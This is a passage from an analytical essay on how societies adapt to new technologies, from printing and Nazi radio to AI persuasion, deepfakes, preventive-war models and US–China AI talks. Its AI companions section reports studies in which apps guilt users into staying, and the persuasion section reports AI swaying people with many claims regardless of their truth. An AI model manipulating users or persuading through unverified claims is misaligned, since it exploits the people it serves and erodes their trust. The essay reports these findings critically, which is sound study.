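Norms can also solve collective action problems, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this argument to the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. But such norms take time to develop, because people must meet the same situation repeatedly while using a technology, see what goes wrong, and agree on which behaviour caused it. This is slow if the harm appears months later or in private. Each person must also come to believe that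 others will object, usually by watching someone break the rule and suffer for it. In 1835 the *New York Sun*, one of the first cheap American dailies, reported that an astronomer had seen winged people on the Moon. American newspaper editors did not adopt their first national code of ethics, which demanded accuracy, until 1923.

Theorists disagree about how much norms depend on repeated dealings. *Social Norms* (Grose and Paternotte, 2013) compares Ken Binmore, who models norms as repeated games, with Cristina Bicchieri, who models them as single encounters. If Binmore is right, a technology that connects strangers weakens a norm at once. Bicchieri's account allows for faster adaptation, because people bring their expectations to dealings with strangers and can apply an old norm as soon as they recognise the situation. Early email users, for example, borrowed the manners of letter-writing.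 Voice cloning is hard to adapt to on either account, because the victim of a faked phone call thinks it is an ordinary call from a relative.

### Printing and the Reformation

Johann Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 European printers had produced nearly eight million books, and better presses, paper and ink eventually cut prices by about 85 percent. Martin Luther published his criticisms of the Catholic Church in 1517. By 1520 he had written 30 publications, which sold more than 300,000 copies.

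In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) tested whether the printing press helped Luther's ideas spread. Simply comparing cities with and without presses would be misleading. The Church was one of the printers' best customers, so cities where it was strong attracted presses, but they also resisted reform. Rubin therefore used a city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press. Most early printers had worked with Gutenberg and kept the recipe for metal type secret, so printing spread outward from Mainz. Rubin argues that distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through the press, after controlling for the city's size, government and distance from the reformers in Wittenberg and Zürich.

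An earlier version of the paper, Rubin (2011), gives estimates for three dates.

| Extra chance of being Protestant if a city had a press by 1500 | Ordinary comparison with controls | Using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| By 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 points |
| By 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| By 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The evidence that printing helped Protestantism spread is stronger than the evidence for how much it helped. The two methods give very different estimates. The ordinary comparison probably understates the effect, but the other method would attribute to printing the effects of anything else that spread outward from Mainz and influenced religion. An effect of 52 points is also hard to take literally when only about a third of German-speaking cities were Protestant by 1530.

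Printers could help spread the Reformation without wanting a religious revolution. Dittmar and Seabold's *Media, markets and institutional change* found that printers produced more Protestant material in cities where more firms were competing when Luther's first arguments circulated. Their *New media and competition* used the deaths of printers, which changed local competition for reasons unrelated to religion, to check that competition affected what printers published. A printer who refused to sell Luther's pamphlets would mostly have lost customers to another printer, so the effect passes the one-agent test for structural risk.

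Many people welcomed the Reformation, and it was not simply a harm. But Europeans had no settled norm for living beside neighbours of another faith, and they fought religious wars for more than a century. The treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 protected some religious minorities in Germany. Printing was only one cause of these wars, alongside the ambitions of princes and the Church's abuses.

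### Printing and witch trials

A new medium can also spread a harmful norm. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was much older, but theologians had developed a new theory that witches formed a conspiracy with the devil. In 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook that combined this theory with instructions for interrogating and convicting suspects.

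Sociologists who compared 553 Central European cities found that the odds of a city holding its first witch trial were about 30 percent higher when printers had issued about three editions of the handbook in the previous ten years instead of one. Cities were also more likely to begin trials if nearby cities had held them, or if trade routes connected them to many other places. The evidence that cities imitated each other is stronger than the evidence that printing spread the trials. Cities close to where the handbook appeared were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones, and the number of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so its association with trials could reflect other changes at the time.

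Officials watched what happened in neighbouring cities, as people do when a norm forms, but they couldn't observe whether the accused were guilty, and confessions under torture seemed to confirm the belief in witchcraft. Printing also helped critics. In 1563 the physician Johann Weyer published a long attack on witch trials, and in 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee published one on their use of torture. Courts still took generations to abandon the trials.

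### Radio in Germany

Radio gave a government direct access to people's homes, and its political effect depended on who ran the stations. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with different access to radio, using signal strength to separate the effect of broadcasts from people's reasons for buying receivers. While the democratic government broadcast political news in its own favour, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the stations. By the election of 5 March, radio was helping the Nazis.

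The Nazi share of the national vote rose from 33.1 percent in November 1932 to 43.9 percent in March 1933. Radio can explain only part of this rise, because the Nazis were also arresting opponents and attacking their meetings. But the reversal is good evidence that listeners had not learned to discount radio itself. They had five weeks to adjust to a change in who was speaking.

Hitler plainly misused radio, and this was easier because the previous government had brought the broadcasting companies fully under state control in 1932. Officials had wanted a broadcaster loyal to them, but the control they established passed to the next government. Changing Hitler's motives would have prevented the propaganda, but an independent broadcaster would have given some protection against any chancellor who wanted to misuse radio.

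### AI that persuades better than experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average change compared with people who had chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

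| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

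Speed explains most of the gap. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and limited it to messages of human length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. The role of the number of claims is less certain, because the researchers changed the speed and length of messages together and did not vary the number of claims separately.

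The systems were general models such as GPT-5.4, so they are an imperfect guide to a world of narrow tools. But a tool built only to write campaign messages could probably work as fast, and it would not need goals of its own.

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. A charity that notices this difference has a good reason to use AI, and its rivals then have a reason to follow. If extra claims persuade people whether or not they are true, a charity that pays to check every claim gains few donors by doing so. False claims could therefore spread without anyone intending to deceive, and one careful charity would barely change the general standard. AI might also leave people better informed, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate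 than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

Persuasive AI raises a control problem resembling the one with German radio. If competing campaigns all rent their models from a few companies, those companies can influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access.

### Fake recordings

Makers of synthetic media, which is realistic sound, pictures or video generated by AI, often don't intend to deceive anyone. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found no deceptive intent in half of them. Some campaigns, for example, used AI to translate speeches. People could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

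Harmless fakes can weaken public knowledge, because every convincing one makes genuine recordings slightly weaker evidence. A politician can exploit the doubt by calling a true report fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation regained some support among people who had read about it, but not among those who had seen a video. Most of these experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so they show how well trust in video used to protect against this tactic. Much of the doubt that politicians exploit may come from people who were making jokes and advertisements.

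### AI companions

AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, compete directly for users' attention. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). In more than a third of cases, the app tried to keep the user talking, for instance by making them feel guilty about leaving. In experiments, such replies led people to write up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. They also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to want to stop using the app, which gives companies some commercial reason for restraint. But a company that mainly measures time spent in its app may notice the extra messages before it notices users' dissatisfaction.

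The evidence on loneliness is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues found in other experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (2025), with 981 participants, those who used a chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so the result may reflect lonely people talking to chatbots more.

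People use AI companions alone, so norms for using them are likely to form slowly. Family and friends can see that a teenager drinks too much, but few people see anyone else's conversations with a companion. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media, 72 percent of teenagers said they had used a companion. Most of their parents had no experience of their own to base advice on.

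### Do people learn to discount new media?

People have often overestimated the power of new media. Newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio, greatly exaggerated the well-known panic over a 1938 American radio play about a Martian invasion. A ratings survey on the evening of the broadcast found that only about 2 percent of respondents were listening to the programme.

Recent measurements also support the sceptics. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Americans' exposure to Russian propaganda accounts on Twitter during the 2016 election. They found that one percent of users received 70 percent of the exposure, and they found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (Ceren Budak and colleagues, 2024) concludes more broadly that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and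 that exposure is concentrated among a small group who already want it.

Persuasion by AI fades too. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The original conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from ordinary voters.

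These results make it unlikely that AI persuasion will quickly change what most people believe. They are less reassuring about a small group that sees a lot of false content, or about repeated conversations with a system that people have come to trust. There is also little sign so far that people discount messages because they come from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to AI, but they cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

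Learning to distrust a medium also has drawbacks. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested common methods of fighting misinformation, such as fact-checks and lessons in spotting false news, in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The methods reduced belief in false statements but also made people more sceptical of true ones. A better norm would be to ask where a recording came from and who vouches for it. This requires news organisations and courts that people trust to check, and that trust takes longer to develop than suspicion.

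### Harms that last after norms catch up

Many AI harms would mostly disappear if everyone learned tomorrow how to treat the new medium. If families agreed on a password for urgent calls, voice-cloning fraud would stop working on them, although earlier victims might never recover their money. Someone who spends too much time with an AI companion can return to their friends, though a teenager can't repeat the years in which most people learn to make friends.

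Harms are harder to reverse when people act on a false belief before they can correct it. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The country's pre-election silence rules made it harder for the media to respond. His party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording changed the result. Any voters who believed it and learned the truth after the election had to wait until the next one to vote again.

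Germans who stopped believing the radio in 1934 could not vote Hitler out, because he had already banned the other parties. His regime lasted until it lost a war that killed tens of millions of people. Religious toleration eventually made it safer to live in a Germany divided by religion, but it came after many people had died, and the division remained.

Violence can follow a broadcast within days. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared Rwandan villages that could receive a radio station inciting violence against the Tutsi minority with villages where hills blocked its signal. He attributed about 10 percent of participation in the 1994 genocide to the broadcasts. Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed perpetrators, thinks face-to-face pressure mattered much more. But even if the broadcasts played only a small part, the deaths they contributed to cannot be undone, and the genocide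 lasted about a hundred days, which left listeners almost no time to learn to distrust the station.

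## Rapid shifts of military power and the risk of war

If a state expects a new technology to make its rival much stronger, it may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. This can happen even when both states would have preferred a compromise, because no court can hold them to an agreement as courts within a country can hold people to theirs.

### Why a promise of restraint is worth little

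Wars are puzzling because they destroy part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose that states A and B dispute territory worth 100, that A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and that the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. On average, A would end the war with 48 and B with 32. Any peaceful division that gives A between 48 and 68 is better for both than fighting.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why leaders who understand the costs of war sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that they know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and they bluff to get better terms. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain once it does.

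A state that expects to be much stronger in a few years will not be satisfied with a division of territory or influence based on today's balance of power. It would gladly promise to demand nothing more, since the promise might protect it while it is weak, but nothing would make it keep its word later. Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown. It can have this fear without expecting an invasion or thinking that the rival's leaders are greedy or dishonest. The risk is structural because even a more peaceful leader in the rising state could not bind his successors.

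### How large and how fast a shift must be

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for when a shift in power leads to war. In its simplest case, two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. The rising state would win a war with probability p this year and p′ next year. Both states value next year's prize at D times this year's, where D is slightly below 1. A war destroys a share w of the prize in every later year, and the winner keeps the rest for good.

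If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p)(1 − w) / (1 − D)

To prevent this, the rising state can at most hand over the whole prize this year. From next year it could get p′(1 − w)/(1 − D) by fighting, so it will accept no less than that. The best the declining state can hope for from peace is therefore

1 + D × [1 − p′(1 − w)] / (1 − D)

Fighting is better when the first amount exceeds the second, which simplifies to

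D × p′ − p > w / (1 − w)

If D is 0.95 and w is 0.2, the threshold is 0.25. If the rising state's chance of winning then jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 in one year, the left side is 0.465 and the declining state attacks. If the same rise takes five equal yearly steps, the left side never exceeds 0.085.

A shift split into five steps can still lead to war, because the declining state can look more than one year ahead. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows that even fairly slow shifts can cause war if they persist. The most the rising state can offer is the whole prize in each of its n years of growth, and then whatever it can spare once it is at full strength. By the same algebra, war follows if Dⁿ × pₙ − p exceeds the threshold, where pₙ is the rising state's chance of winning after n years.

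| Time for the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 (illustration) | Highest value one year ahead | Highest value over any number of years | Result with a threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.465 | 0.465 | War |
| 5 years | 0.085 | 0.34 | War |
| 10 years | 0.04 | 0.22 | A peaceful bargain exists |
| 20 years | 0.01 | 0.07 | A peaceful bargain exists |

With these numbers, a bargain exists only if the rise takes about nine years or longer. Narrow tools might plausibly make technology advance 1.5 to 3 times as fast. A twenty-year rise would then take about thirteen years at the low end of that range, which still allows a bargain, but just under seven years at the high end, which is too short. These estimates probably overstate the effect, because military power also depends on population, money and training, which the tools would speed up less.

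The model assumes that the prize stays constant, that a war is decisive and that both sides know the chances of winning. Real wars often end in a partial settlement, which gives a declining state less reason to start a war. But no government could hand over everything it values for ten years, so real bargains may fail after smaller shifts than those in the model.

Powell applies the same reasoning to the advantage of striking first. Suppose a state's chance of winning is p + f if it attacks and p − f if its rival does. A state that keeps talking gives its rival a chance to attack first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If both states care enough about the future, bargaining breaks down when 2f exceeds w/(1 − w). Fearon compares the states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back.

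A concession can also shift power itself. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Powell finds that a concession makes war certain in this way only if it causes a large jump in power.

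Powell also describes how the cost of armaments can lead to war. A state may prefer fighting one war to paying indefinitely for the forces that deter a threat. Faster technological change could strengthen this incentive by making weapons obsolete sooner, which would raise the yearly cost of deterrence.

### Railways and the First World War

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of railway timetables before the First World War comes from a long dispute among historians. In *War by Timetable* (1969), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that the great powers' mobilisation plans had led to a war their leaders had not wanted. Armies moved by rail, and planners had fixed the movements of thousands of trains in advance. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia's larger but slower army was ready. Once Russia ordered general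 mobilisation on 30 July 1914, every day of delay made that plan less likely to work. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait.

On 1 August the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he asked Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise such a move. After the war, the general who had run the army's railway section published a book arguing that the move had been possible. Moltke may therefore have refused more because he was unwilling to depart from the timetable than because the railways could not handle the change.

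The political scientist Marc Trachtenberg disputes the idea that the plans took control away from governments. He argues that political leaders chose mobilisation knowing that it meant war. Fearon adds that the military advantages of striking first became a concern only late in the crisis, and that leaders still had competing political reasons not to strike first right up to the end. The German chancellor wanted Russia to look like the aggressor so that Britain would stay neutral. If going first had seemed decisive, he could hardly have waited for Russia.

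The fear of Russia's growth is better supported. French loans were helping to pay for new railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border faster, and Russia planned to complete a large expansion of its army by 1917. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled Moltke telling him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight before the expansion was complete. A stronger Russia could also have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austria-Hungary regarded as a threat to its survival. Fearon points out that a Russian promise of restraint would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

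Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. But the fear made them more willing to risk war if Russia refused. Some historians, following Fritz Fischer, think Germany's leaders wanted a war to expand their power, in which case better railway plans would have changed little.

The railway lines Russia had not yet finished probably mattered more in 1914 than the railway timetables already in force. Railways were by then more than eighty years old, but even a mature technology can shift military power rapidly when a large country catches up with its neighbours. A slow average pace of invention therefore does not rule out a dangerous few years.

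### Can better sensing expose nuclear forces?

Nuclear weapons make preventive war less attractive by raising w. If war would destroy half of the prize, the threshold in Powell's condition is 1, and no shift in power can reach it. But this effect depends on each side having a second-strike force, nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Otherwise, the side that attacks first might escape most of the destruction.

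States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in concrete silos or by hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate missiles were making silos less safe, and that better sensors were making submarines and mobile launchers easier to find. Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, and image-recognition software can search far more of them than human analysts could. At sea, software can search the noise from many underwater microphones for faint signs of a submarine. All of these are narrow tools, and people would still decide whether to attack.

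A successful disarming strike would still require extraordinary reliability. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one. About ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be less than 1 in 30,000. At 99 percent per launcher, the chance of complete success would be only 37 percent, and raising it to 90 percent would require 99.9 percent per launcher. In practice, the outcomes would be correlated, since one good decoy design could save many launchers and one broken command network could disable them all.

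Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI was unlikely to make a fully disarming strike possible against a major nuclear power, because an attacker would have to defeat several kinds of weapon at once with almost no room for error. Defenders can also use AI, for example to plan less predictable patrols or produce more convincing decoys. Opinions differ most about submarines. Researchers at the Australian National University forecast in 2020 that the oceans would likely become transparent by the 2050s. Small arsenals are more exposed than large ones. Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy that could follow it would have overcome most of the difficulty of a disarming strike.

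Fear of a disarming strike can also make forces less safe, even if the strike would fail. A government that doubts whether its missiles would survive can build more of them, let local commanders fire them, or prepare to launch them as soon as sensors report an attack. In its December 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and was developing the ability to launch on warning. Launch on warning makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed but a false alarm more dangerous. In November 1979, a training scenario on an American warning computer looked like a full Soviet attack, and officers had only minutes to find the mistake.

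In a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer warned that AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation even if armies used it only in their conventional forces. Surveillance meant to find conventional missiles, for instance, may also find nuclear ones. Over the next decade or two, narrow tools seem more likely to make nuclear states nervous than to disarm the largest of them. The danger is greater for a small nuclear state facing a much richer rival, because it has fewer weapons and can spend less on countermeasures.

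### How often do states fight over a future shift?

Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But most studies of preventive war treat fear of decline as one motive among several, and Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that it is rarely enough by itself to cause a war.

The United States had the clearest opportunity for preventive war in modern history. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them, but it did not attack. It had few bombs in the early years, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response, and many American officials thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong. American intelligence also expected the Soviet Union to take several years longer to build its first bomb than it did. The Kennedy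 administration later considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without interference.

Limited preventive attacks have been more common. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. This fits the condition, because w is low for a single raid when the victim cannot retaliate strongly. Full preventive wars between great powers are less likely, though one could do more harm than dozens of raids.

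Military technology also spreads slowly. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that how readily countries adopt an innovation depends on its cost and on how much they must reorganise their armed forces to use it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but carriers did not dominate naval war until the 1940s, and few countries ever operated large ones. Navies had to train pilots and deck crews and develop new tactics, often against the wishes of officers who had built their careers on battleships.

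Slow adoption gives other states time to respond before the balance shifts, but it can also make a shift last longer, because rivals cannot quickly copy a country that has learned to use the technology. Cheap drones have spread faster. In the war that began in 2022, Russia and Ukraine copied many of each other's designs and methods within months, which made it hard for either to keep an advantage. The worst case for Powell's condition is a technology that one state can adopt quickly and others cannot. Software for finding hidden missiles could be one example, if it runs on satellites that only a few countries have.

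States also often misjudge who is stronger. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake because they had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and proving those claims would have revealed how Japan planned to win.

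A declining state that fails to notice its rival's progress has no reason for a preventive war, so ignorance can keep the peace. Ignorance can also make a state fear a shift that isn't happening. American politicians warned in the late 1950s of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until reconnaissance satellites showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. New narrow tools could be harder to assess than missiles, because satellites can't observe software and nobody knows how well it works in combat until it is used there.

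Better information would reduce the number of wars that begin with a bluff, but it would not solve the commitment problem. Powell describes how Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it grew surer that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. Tools that accurately forecast a rival's growth could likewise make a preventive attack more tempting.

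### Treaties that slow a shift

A treaty can reduce the commitment problem by limiting how strong either side can become, or how quickly. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to accept such limits, because they may save it from attack. European states that won territory sometimes did something similar by letting their rivals make compensating gains.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. A defence too small to stop a full attack might still have stopped the few missiles an enemy had left after suffering a first strike. By keeping defences small, the treaty preserved both sides' ability to retaliate.

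Both countries could check most of this from space, and they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites detected a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet leaders admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation and agreed to dismantle it. The treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice. Either side could leave, but a nationwide defence takes many years to build, so the other would have had time to respond.

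New technology had already strained the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 1985, when the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based defences that used lasers and other new methods. Many in Congress and several of the treaty's negotiators disagreed. Narrow AI tools create the same difficulty for treaties that rely on counting weapons. Inspectors can count interceptors and submarines, but they cannot easily tell whether a satellite's new software tracks weather or missile launchers, and the satellite's owner could change the software overnight.

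Governments could still limit the inputs the tools need or how armed forces use them. They could agree not to follow each other's missile submarines in certain waters, or to introduce new interceptors over ten years instead of two. Such terms would help even if they only delayed a shift in power, because a few extra years made a bargain possible in the illustration above.

Political conditions for such agreements are poor. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gives one reason in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*: the United States leads in AI, but China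 is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side can therefore hope that the balance will shift in its favor, and would have to give up that hope to accept a limit.

### Crisis channels and the US–China AI line

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, some messages between Moscow and Washington took about half a day to transmit and translate, which would have used up much of a crisis compressed into 31 hours. The two governments set up a direct line in 1963. A direct line helps when the danger comes from a misunderstanding, because one side can quickly explain a failed test or an unusual movement of forces. It does little about a commitment problem, because faster communication doesn't make a rising state's promises more binding.

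On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two countries were due to hold the dialogue by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Both governments described the arrangement in similar terms, although the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

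The incidents that prompted it involved autonomous agents, which are not narrow tools, but states could also mistake an accident with a narrow tool for an attack. If an American program that searches for weaknesses in computer networks accidentally spread into a Chinese power station, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the intrusion was deliberate. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that November, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was an accident.

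Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle them. On 17 November, two days before the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

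The meeting in Shenzhen was friendly but produced few details. China's account mentioned more cooperation on AI, and neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Rediff, 2026). The reported agreement is broader than a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the other could verify compliance, and the agreement would not stop a preventive war, because people would start one deliberately. By late November, neither government had announced that the AI channel was working.

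The United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). American officials see such controls as a way to keep a rival from catching up, but China may see them as an attempt to make American superiority permanent. A government that expects to fall further behind has more reason to act early. The channel does not address this dispute.

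American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, although the American side gave no details of any agreements. Beijing suspended the two countries' existing hotline in August 2022 in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The two sides used it little even after they agreed to restore it in November 2023. A new channel will be of little use in a crisis if either government again cuts contact to show its anger. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Routine exchanges about minor incidents would help build that habit and let officials test the line when little is at stake.

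## Does faster technology raise or lower total risk?

If harmful technologies arrive three times as fast and society takes as long as before to respond to each, the adaptation gap triples, and so does the harm in an average year. But the same technologies would have done their harm later anyway, so total harm need not rise much unless the harms make each other worse. The difference between yearly and total harm matters most for a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, because the relevant measure is the chance that it ever happens, and faster technology could lower that chance.

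### State risk and transition risk

State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Two countries with nuclear missiles aimed at each other run some risk of war every year, even if nobody invents anything. Transition risk comes from moving from one technological condition to the next, such as the first release of a new kind of engineered organism, and is the same however long the move takes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and points out that slowing down adds state risk while leaving this kind of transition risk unchanged.

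Suppose a civilisation must get through ten risky transitions to reach a safe condition. On a slow path this takes 100 years, with a state risk of 0.1 percent a year and a risk of 0.5 percent at each transition. The chance of surviving is 0.999¹⁰⁰ × 0.995¹⁰, or about 86 percent, so the total risk is about 14 percent. A path ten times as fast has 10 years of state risk. If haste doubles the risk of each transition to 1 percent, the total risk is about 10.5 percent. The two paths are equally dangerous if haste raises the risk of each transition to about 1.4 percent.

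An average year on the fast path is about seven times as dangerous as one on the slow path. People on the fast path would have good reason to be afraid, even though they would be more likely to reach safety.

The comparison assumes that the danger ends with the last transition. If the state risk of 0.1 percent a year continued, both paths would be exposed to it for the whole century, and the fast path would have the higher total risk, about 18 percent against 14 percent. The case for speed therefore depends on having a reason to expect safety after the last transition.

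### Why growth might lead to safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give an economic argument that faster technology can lower total risk. They begin with a model in which the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time. A society that moves through the same levels of technology twice as fast spends half as long at each, which halves that area. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

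In this model, stopping technological development does not prevent catastrophe, because even a small constant hazard eventually leads to one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

They then let society pay for safety:

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

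Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, x is the share of this potential consumption that they keep, and δ̄ is a constant. People give up the rest for safety, for instance by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a profitable but risky process. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β how strongly sacrifice lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive and that β is greater than both α and 1. Because β is above 1, safety spending has diminishing returns.

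The simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. With these values, if technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share, x, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and put the whole gain into safety, both x and the hazard fall by half. Growth therefore always makes it possible to reduce the hazard without lowering living standards.

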